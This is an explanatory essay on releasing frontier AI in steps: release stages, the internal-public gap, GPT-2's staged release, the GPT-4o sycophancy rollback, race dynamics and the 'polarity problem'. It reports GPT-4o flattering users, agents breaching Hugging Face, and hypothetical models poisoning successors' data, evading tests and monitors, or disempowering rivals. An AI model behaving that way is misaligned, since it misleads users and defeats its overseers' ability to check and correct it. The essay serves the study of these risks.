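# Releasing Advanced AI in Steps, and the Balance of Power Among Developers and States

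## What does it mean to release advanced AI in steps?

Incremental release means making successively stronger AI systems available in small steps, instead of holding them back and releasing one very strong system at the end. Supporters hope that people will learn from each system while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version "iterative deployment". In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described this as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" and helping society adjust. The debate is mainly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached.

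An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to a machine they don't control. What a developer can still do about a model after releasing it depends mostly on whether others have the file.

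### From training to open weights

Suppose a company has begun to train a new frontier model. For now, only a small group of staff can use it, through checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Outsiders may not know that it exists. The company can undo this step completely by stopping the run and deleting the copies, unless the model has already acted on the outside world. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes such a case, tracing the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents to a point in development well before the final version.

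Internal testing comes next, though it overlaps with training. Staff look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, sometimes with outside help, and the company can still discard the model at this stage. Until recently, outside testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research, which does such testing itself. OpenAI has started to give some of them earlier access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of the four is sending six people for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that they may tell the public what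 limits they worked under.

Internal deployment begins when the company puts the model to practical work, such as writing code, running experiments or producing training data for the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much the internal version can differ from the one customers get. Employees may run a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it change code or launch training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this, because internal use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and independent research that regulators can draw on for a product on the market. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking them independently.

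The company can end an internal deployment at any time by switching the model off, but it cannot so easily take back the code the model wrote or the data it produced. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a compromised model, or one with aims its developers did not intend, could poison the training data of its successors.

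Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems that only the developing organization can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that a company sells but also uses for its most sensitive work, so they define the category by the task instead. Their definition seems better for a regulator who wants to know where the risks are. But how far a company is ahead of the public depends on how long only the company can use a model, which may be a short time or the model's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

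In a limited release, the developer gives selected outside customers, partners or agencies access to the model. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of technology partners for defensive work. The developer can watch what these users do, and the users can judge the model for themselves. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can also cut off their access. There is a small risk that other people gain access, because users can share screens and passwords, as Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The risk is much greater if the partners hold the weights.

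Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays, through a product or a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests to the model). Journalists, academics, competitors and ordinary users can now examine it, and the company can still ban an account, restrict a function or withdraw the model. OpenAI reports that it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing two of its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. But withdrawing a model does not affect any systems that rivals have already trained on its outputs, using a technique called distillation.

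The last step is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, study it closely and retrain it, which includes training away its safeguards. The developer cannot see who is using the model or how, and it cannot recall the files. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced. Weights can also leak before the developer publishes them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. People still need the hardware to run a model they have downloaded, which is one reason *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release (whether a component is available, and to whom) from access (whether people have the resources and skills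 to use it).

Many models stop at public release, and some stop earlier. Supporters of incremental release emphasize public release through the company's own servers because anybody can examine the model there and the company can still switch it off.

### Three meanings of "step by step"

Releasing advanced AI in steps can mean three things. A developer can make each model only slightly more capable than the last. It can give more people access to a given model over time. Or it can lift restrictions on use gradually, for instance by allowing fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) only after some months. *Staged release*, a forum post that tried to define one of the terms in use, lists close equivalents of all three and finds no precise definition behind them.

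A developer can widen access to a model gradually even when that model is far more capable than the last one it released. Suppose a company's public model can handle office tasks that take a person an hour. Over two years the company trains three stronger models and releases none of them. Its fourth can carry out a month-long project alone. The company gives this model to twenty firms in March, to two thousand in June and to everyone in September. Access widens in modest steps, and the first twenty firms may well find faults that the company then repairs. But the public still goes from hour-long tasks to month-long projects in a single jump. Nobody outside the company has used the models in between, so schools, courts and security teams have missed whatever they would have learned from them.

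A company may also do the reverse, releasing slightly better models every few weeks and giving each to everybody at once. *Staged release* is skeptical of widening access gradually in this case, because small jumps in capability hardly need smoothing. The post makes an exception for when even a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. It also acknowledges that releasing a model to a small group first is more useful when the company is bad at testing its models beforehand.

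Strictly speaking, incremental release concerns the size of each increase in capability. Widening access and lifting restrictions are ways to manage an increase after it has happened.

### The internal-public gap and the lead

The rest of the argument uses two measures. The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. The term comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay that doesn't count limited release to partners as public release, and guesses that such limited release misses most of the benefits. The lead is how far, in months or capability, the first developer or state is ahead of the next.

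Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have models numbered by capability. At the start of the year, the public can use a level 4 model. Alder starts using a level 5 model in-house in January, and Birch does the same in March. Alder moves to level 6 in July and releases its level 5 model to the public in September.

| Month | Alder's best in-house | Birch's best in-house | Best public model | Alder's lead | Alder's internal-public gap |
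|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 level | 1 level |
| March | 5 | 5 | 4 | none | 1 level |
| July | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 level | 2 levels |
| September | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 level | 1 level |

In March, Alder had no lead over Birch, but the public was still one level behind. Measured in time, Alder reached level 5 two months before Birch and eight months before the public. A close rival can bring the public up to date when the leader will not. If Birch had released its level 5 model in April, there would have been no gap between Alder and the public until July, even if Alder had released nothing.

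In the September row, Alder has made a public release but is already using a better model itself. Regular releases therefore don't prove that the gap is small. One AI researcher, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expected companies to go further by keeping their large models unreleased and selling only cheaper ones distilled from them.

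The two distances also affect each other. When a leader releases a model, rivals can use it in their own research or distill it, and the lead shrinks. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this speeds up AI development generally. It says this is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but that the benefits probably outweigh it.

### Where the idea came from

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it was worried about misuse. It called this a "staged release" (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI already had the largest version in February, when *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) announced it, so only public access advanced in steps. With GPT-3 in 2020, the company kept the weights and let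 approved applicants use the model through an API. Its reasons, according to OpenAI (2020), included earning revenue and being able to broaden access over time and end it for applications that did harm.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied a theory for this arrangement, in which people can use an AI system at arm's length without getting what they would need to alter or rebuild it. The developer needs to control who may use the system and for what. It also needs to control modification and reproduction, since a user who can retrain the model can remove the other controls. GPT-3 fits the definition, but GPT-2 does not, because anyone who downloaded a version could change it. Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model file is both information and a tool. A developer that hands over the file cannot restrict it to harmless uses or take it back. If the developer keeps the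 file and only lets people use the model, it can restrict uses and withdraw access, at least to a degree.

The obvious objection is that this leaves the developer with a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He added that handing out copies lets each user decide how to use the technology, but gives them no say over how others use it. His second point is a good one, but the first depends on institutions that still have to be built. Until they exist, the objection remains valid for any company that sets the rules alone.

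Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, then put the options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (users reach the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers), API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. More open releases allow more outside research and auditing and concentrate power less, but they make misuse harder for the developer to control. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is a schedule for moving along the scale, while the other five levels are positions on it. Solaiman also found that after GPT-2 the more powerful language models, especially those of large companies, tended towards the closed end.

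In February 2023 the emphasis moved from access to capability. OpenAI said it wanted to deploy "successively more powerful systems" and gain experience with each, because it thought a gradual transition to AI that is generally smarter than humans would be better than a sudden one. It wanted to minimize situations where the world has "one shot to get it right". It also said it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

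Releasing advanced AI in steps rests on three assumptions. The first is that the lessons from each release arrive before the developer has built the next model or the one after. The second is that rivals stay close enough that no single company or state can pull far ahead between releases. The third is that the leader keeps releasing, even when it might earn more by using its best model for in-house research than by offering it as a product. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer on this last point in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about results.

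## Why would many small steps be safer than one large one?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave four main reasons for releasing its systems one after another on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI generally smarter than humans). People get time to learn what the systems do well and badly, and to decide what they want from them. Institutions get time to write rules, and the economy gets time to adjust. The developer learns from each system how to handle the next. The benefits also reach people early, and OpenAI expected this to spread power more widely and bring in ideas from outside.

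These reasons rested on the difficulty of predicting how AI would develop and be used. OpenAI wrote that most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan without experience. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI added that laboratory research cannot reveal all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* restated the argument in 2025. The company used to expect AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. A developer who expects this can only practice for that moment by treating today's weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes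 safety".

The point about benefits supports early release more than gradual release, because a single large release at the end would also spread the benefits, only later. The points about adaptation, institutions and learning support small steps, but only if capability rises without big jumps, failures show up while they still do little damage, lessons from one model hold for the next, and new models come no faster than people can respond.

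### What holding back stores up

Supporters also argue that delaying a release makes the eventual jump in capability larger, which is hard to dispute if the company keeps building better models in the meantime.

A second version of the argument is about computing power. A "compute overhang" is a stock of hardware that developers could use to train much stronger systems but don't yet know how to use well. If AI research stopped for five years while chip makers carried on, the first group to find a better training method afterwards could build something far beyond any earlier system almost at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this in the 2023 essay as a reason to reach AGI soon. Lovely quotes him in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* as expecting a slower "takeoff" (the climb from human-level AI to much stronger systems) if there is "less of a compute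 overhang".

Scott Alexander explains the reasoning for small steps in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Giant computers are slow to build and easy to notice. If researchers have already found most of the easy improvements in algorithms, AI can only advance about as fast as people add hardware. But if those improvements remain undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than humans might find them and make itself vastly smarter before anyone noticed.

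This version is mostly about when to develop AI, not when to release it. It also assumes that AI companies don't affect how fast the supply of chips grows. Lovely objects that Altman's own plans to expand chip production would add to the overhang he warned about. Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not an idle stock. But Lovely's objection mostly stands, because a company can switch chips from serving customers to training a new model as soon as someone finds a better method.

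### Does capability rise smoothly?

Iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025) for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He doubted that OpenAI's systems meet this condition, because some new ones could differ a great deal from the ones before. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz names five plausible jumps from OpenAI alone: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1, and the research tool Deep Research. He based this list on how the releases felt, not on a measurement. But OpenAI itself called models that reason step by step before answering a "new paradigm", in the same document in which it argues for continuity.

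Even smooth progress can produce an abrupt change in what a model can do. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 50 steps, and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds about once in 13, and at 99% it succeeds three times in five. These modest gains per step take the model from useless to dangerous. Real systems can often recover from mistakes, which makes the change less sharp. A developer that tests the individual steps as well as the whole break-in would also have some warning, so how sudden a new ability seems depends partly on what people have been measuring.

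Smooth progress can also be very fast. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. If a company released a new model every three months during those three years, its twelve releases would each add less than seven percentage points on average. Those steps would be small by most standards, but a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have time to pass only one.

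### GPT-2: four steps and no disaster

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the earliest test of whether problems show up while the stakes are low.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did or reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the full model because of concerns about malicious use |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs and a first tool for detecting them |
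| August | 774 million | Had four research partners studying misuse, bias and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | Reported no strong evidence of misuse |

Solaiman and colleagues explained that pausing between releases gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave the four partners it listed in August access to the unreleased full-size model. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and a center at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists could use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI also said it would monitor how people used the 774-million-parameter model and that malicious use could change its plans.

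In one of the Cornell experiments, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples. By November, OpenAI could compare people's credibility ratings across model sizes. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The small gain from the last step made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Small steps are meant to work this way, since a developer can see gains leveling off only if it measures several sizes.

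The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful system would need at least 99.9%. OpenAI found people discussing spam and phishing, but it found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

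OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could learn about misuse only from its partners and from what people did or said in public. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or some misuse may have gone unseen. Releasing the model in steps gave OpenAI a chance to stop before the next size, but it never had to. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

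MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called OpenAI's decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company for considering, before releasing a model, how people might misuse it.

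In 2025 OpenAI itself sided with the critics. It said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then believed AGI would arrive in a single moment. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected. He wrote on X that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, according to Nolan, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one. He said that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, a news report from the same week, quotes him as conceding that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but adding that this did not make it responsible given the information available in 2019.

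OpenAI's earlier statements support Brundage. In 2019 it said it was withholding GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. In 2024 it still described GPT-2 as a staged release meant to give people time to assess the model, and said that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He argued that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, its staff may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything.

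### GPT-4o: a fault that testing missed

Unlike GPT-2, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, produced a failure for OpenAI to learn from. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

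OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. It also compared the reactions of a small number of users who were given the update with those of people on the old version, and those with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related issues, but no test in its launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called that the wrong decision.

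Those reactions were misleading because OpenAI had started to reward the model partly for getting a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Its test then measured, in effect, whether users liked the model, so it could favor the same agreeable answers. The company believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

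Supporters of incremental release can point out that public use exposed the update's sycophancy within days, and that OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model itself. OpenAI also learned that users were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had been a year earlier, which it could hardly have discovered in a laboratory. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to block launches over behavior problems even when its metrics looked good.

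But OpenAI probably didn't need hundreds of millions of people to find this fault. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, which have a section on sycophancy. The company could have tested for it, and its own experts had given warnings. It had also tried the update on a small group first, as advocates of gradual access recommend. But exposing more people to a model only helps if someone is looking for the right problems, and OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from its trial because it measured approval.

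The fault in the GPT-4o update was also easy to see and reverse. Users may not notice a subtler one, and withdrawing a model doesn't help anyone who has already acted on its bad advice. Public release also can't give early warning of harm that a model does inside the company beforehand. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI answers that it tests models before and after release. The GPT-4o update shows that testing before release can be poor even at a company that takes this view.

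### Do the lessons carry over?

In their 2019 work on GPT-2, OpenAI and its partners studied fake news, propaganda and spam. Little of that work would have helped with the problem of 2025, a chatbot that told lonely or angry people what they wanted to hear. Some lessons lasted longer, such as the value of being able to withdraw a model. In its 2025 document, OpenAI described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

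Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for now, given proper precautions, but he worries that at some level of capability, methods that have worked on every earlier model will stop working. He expects this to happen at about the time failures become far more dangerous, because the same new abilities would cause both. A model clever enough to get around its safety training may also be clever enough to get around the tests and monitoring. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster, but in this case they would tend to fail together. Years of good results with weaker models would then make people confident in these protections just as they stopped working.

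One reply is that when steps are small, what a safety team learns from one model has to apply only to a slightly stronger one. That team is better prepared than a team whose last experience was with a model three generations older. This is a good reply if safety methods become less effective gradually, because the team will see them getting worse. But if the methods fail suddenly at some level of capability, the last model below that level may look perfectly safe, however small the step.

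The other reply is that OpenAI does not intend to keep releasing everything. When a model's risks become unacceptable, the company says, it may test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. Mowshowitz would approve, since he thinks iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". But someone has to recognize when to stop, and OpenAI's document gives no measurable sign of when that is. Mowshowitz would also allow a company to be bolder with models it can still switch off than with open-weight models.

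### Can people keep up?

Alexander accepted most of OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual change but argued that it supported a different policy. A company that wanted society to adjust would wait to release each new system until people had adapted to the last one and researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

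He also argued that the research behind harmless chatbots brings dangerous AI closer and leaves less time to learn how to control it. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from about 2043 to 2031, although he suspected that they had overreacted.

OpenAI hadn't explained its hurry in detail, so Alexander reconstructed the case for it himself. Besides the compute argument, he considered two others. The first was that researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, so a careful company should hurry now, build a lead, and use it for safety work when AI is close to being dangerous. The second was that a frightening but limited AI accident might finally make governments act, so it would be good to have that accident well before a catastrophe is possible.

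He was skeptical of both. Competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so it is unclear whether any company can keep a lead long enough to use it. The safety researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also depends on companies becoming cautious later, when caution will be most damaging to them, and on governments responding sensibly to the accident.

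Alexander's objection is convincing as a case against rapid development, but less so as a case against releasing what a company has already built. A developer that delays a finished model but continues its research gives the public no extra time to prepare for later models. His schedule also requires the company to slow its research, and OpenAI's defenders can reply that one company slowing down alone would mostly let others take the lead.

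Launches themselves may also make rivals hurry. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in spending on AI, and points out that this would have happened whether progress was continuous or not. If every company gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, it also becomes harder for one of them to wait. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, for example, Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI's revised safety framework left room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company's earlier rule was to release nothing above "medium" risk.

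OpenAI can reply that secrecy does little to hold rivals back once they know that something is possible. The GPT-2 record supports this. By August 2019, with the full model still unreleased, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. But while OpenAI's announcement had encouraged imitators, they had also copied its caution. Six months after the announcement, none of those groups had published a model of that size. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases, and the startup AI21 Labs had limited its text generator to the size that others had already made public.

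## What balance of power does incremental release assume?

Supporters of incremental release usually picture several developers of similar strength. When one of them releases a stronger model, the others learn what is now possible and can use the model in their own research. Security teams get new tools at about the same time as attackers, and officials can see what developers can build. Before long, another developer releases something better. Nobody gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals.

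This idea dates back to OpenAI's founding in 2015, when Elon Musk, one of its founders, said the best defense against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the remark in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), then examines the other effects openness would have.

The other developers only need to be close enough behind the leader to respond before it can use its advantage against them.

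### Three balances of power

Incremental release assumes that power stays balanced among companies, between companies and governments, and among states. Customers and rivals need an alternative to the leading company's AI. A government must still be able to enforce its laws against a company whose AI is better than the government's. No state should be able to use AI to coerce all the others. A release that improves one of these balances can upset another.

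If an American company publishes the weights of its best model, other companies catch up immediately and the US government no longer depends on a single supplier. But foreign armed forces can download the model too, so the United States loses whatever lead the model gave it. If the company instead gives the model only to US agencies and a few partners, the government gains power relative to the company, while other states fall further behind.

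What a company is open about also matters. Bostrom points out that if a company is open about its capabilities, a government can see when and where to step in, which makes nationalization easier. Publishing code makes nationalization harder, because development then spreads across many groups and countries, leaving less for any one government to seize. Sharing algorithms also makes computing power more important, which tends to favor those who are already rich or powerful. But he allows that if hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could take everything the others have published, add the idea and win.

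The main worry in the blog Planned Obsolescence is the balance between companies and governments. As AI gets better at finding software flaws or committing fraud, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, the police and the military might have to depend on that company. In the post's example, we might have "to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could also refuse to sell its best system and use it to develop weapons. The post considers keeping several companies at the same level, but says this would be difficult to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety.

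Some people don't want a balance among states. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20 to 30 year technological lead of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War, which defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. If AI progress becomes very fast, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough. Someone who shares his view may still want strong competition among American companies. But a public release that helps those companies keep up with each other also helps Chinese companies, unless the developer can block their access to the model.

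### Sharing tightens the race

Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them can then build something close to the best AI, and the last stage of the race becomes tighter. One group is then less likely to monopolize the benefits, but the leader also loses the freedom to slow down.

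Bostrom imagines that the leading developer has a working AI but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. A developer that is a year ahead can do this and still be first, but one that is only three months ahead would finish three months after a rival that skipped the work. Having more rivals makes it more likely that at least one would skip it.

Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race may lose by choosing the safe one. A developer with a large lead could use the slower AI for a while as it looked for a faster safe design or tried to get others to agree not to launch unsafe systems. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument about states. He says a two-month lead over China would leave "no margin at all for safety", whereas a two-year lead could allow a six-month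 delay at a critical moment.

Openness also has advantages for safety. Bostrom suggested that developers can more easily fool themselves about their AI's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outside researchers could correct this. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to cut corners. Still, he tentatively concluded that the effects of closer competition look bad for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). He favored openness about safety methods, and generally about goals and plans, over openness about code.

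His argument applies less strongly to incremental release through an API, because rivals don't get the code or weights. But for the same reason, such a release does less to even out power. Supporters face a tradeoff, because the more a release helps rivals catch up, the less time the leader has left for safety work. Their best answer is that a leader that has learned from public use all along needs less time at the end. This answer works for problems that public use can reveal, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, but not for a control method that the developer can only build and test on the finished system.

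Bostrom also considered a compromise in which developers are open now and become secretive when AI gets dangerous. Early openness has little downside, since most of what a developer publishes today would have spread anyway by the time it matters. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. Incremental release has the same weakness, because rivals and governments may come to depend on releases that the leading developer is free to end.

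### The polarity problem

A leader can make its position permanent only if it can act before others can protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this as the "polarity problem", the question of how likely the future is to have one dominant superintelligence instead of several.

In their model, the first AI system that is powerful enough to act on its own plans an attack on every potential rival, since a rival might one day stop it from getting what it wants. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense. A second system arrives later and starts preparing a defense. The first system ends up alone if

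attack time < lag + defense time.

Suppose the second system arrives 15 days after the first and needs 3 days to defend itself. It is safe by day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare is too late, and both systems survive. But if the second system arrives after 60 days and the first can prepare an attack in 6, the first wins before the second exists. If an attack takes less time to prepare than a defense, the first system wins even if the second arrives almost immediately after it.

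The model assumes that both systems take the same time to become powerful, so that time drops out of the inequality. Growing quickly still helps the first system, because gaining a lot of power during its lead lets it attack sooner, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count as a shorter attack time. The inequality also makes sense if a company or a government directs the system.

They suspect that attack will often be quicker than defense, at least in hacking. If an attacker and a defender each have enough resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. The defender is safe only when it can find and repair nearly all its flaws, so very large investments may favor defense. In one of their examples, somebody who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defense to take days, should put the chance of a single winner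 at 92% or more. The figure depends on those expectations, since nobody has measured any of the three times for systems like these.

Incremental release could help on the right-hand side of the inequality. If rivals learn from each release, the lag gets shorter. If defenders use the released models to repair their systems, they need less time to prepare once a more powerful system appears. But a release does little to slow a leader that is using a better model in-house.

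Incremental release is only worth doing if several powerful systems are safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think they are. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, so a world with one superintelligence has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a world with many, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive by forming coalitions with these and other systems, as small states do. They accept that constant conflict among the systems could reverse this conclusion.

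Their argument depends on the systems failing independently, which Bostrom had already questioned. AIs copied from one template, or varied only slightly, might all have the same flaw, and then a hundred of them would be no safer than one. Such similarity is more likely when developers share code and methods. Planned Obsolescence describes a related risk involving the American and Chinese militaries. If both rely on AI systems trained in similar ways, and neither system is loyal, the systems might cooperate against both governments. Having several developers therefore protects people better against a company or state that wants too much power than against a flaw that all the AIs share.

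### How a small lead can grow

A lead that stays the same in months can become much larger in capability if progress speeds up. As an illustration, suppose capability doubles every 4 months and Alder is 3 months ahead of Birch. Alder's AI is then about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as capable as Birch's.

Suppose that Alder's AI becomes good enough to speed up Alder's own research, so that its capability doubles every 2 months. In half a year, Alder's capability doubles three times, while Birch's, still growing at the old pace, doubles one and a half times. Alder's advantage grows to a factor of 2^(0.75 + 3 − 1.5), or about 4.8. Birch would then need 9 months at its own pace to reach the level Alder has already reached, although it started only 3 months behind.

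Birch might speed up too, so its position after six months depends on when it gets AI that is good enough.

| What happens during the six months | Alder's advantage at the end | Time Birch needs to reach Alder's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 1.7 times | 3 months |
| Only Alder speeds up | 4.8 times | 9 months |
| Birch speeds up 3 months after Alder | 2.8 times | 3 months |
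| Both speed up at once | 1.7 times | 1.5 months |

In the third row, Birch builds its own research AI three months after Alder and then improves just as fast. Birch is never more than three months behind, yet Alder's advantage grows from 1.7 to 2.8 times. Planned Obsolescence warns that today's gaps of a few months could become far larger gaps in capability in this way. The last row shows what public release could achieve: if Alder lets Birch use its research AI from the start, the advantage doesn't grow and the lead in time halves.

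Supporters of incremental release can cite this as a reason for releasing research AI in particular. Critics can answer that both companies in the last row are now advancing twice as fast, and that the gap between them gives Alder half as much time to spend on safety.

Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether an advantage of 4.8 times would be decisive. Alder might only have a better product, or it might be able to break into Birch's computers without Birch being able to stop it. The result also depends on Alder's speedup lasting. If Alder runs short of computing power after two months, its advantage peaks at about 2.4 times, and Birch may catch up.

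### Does AI already speed up its own development?

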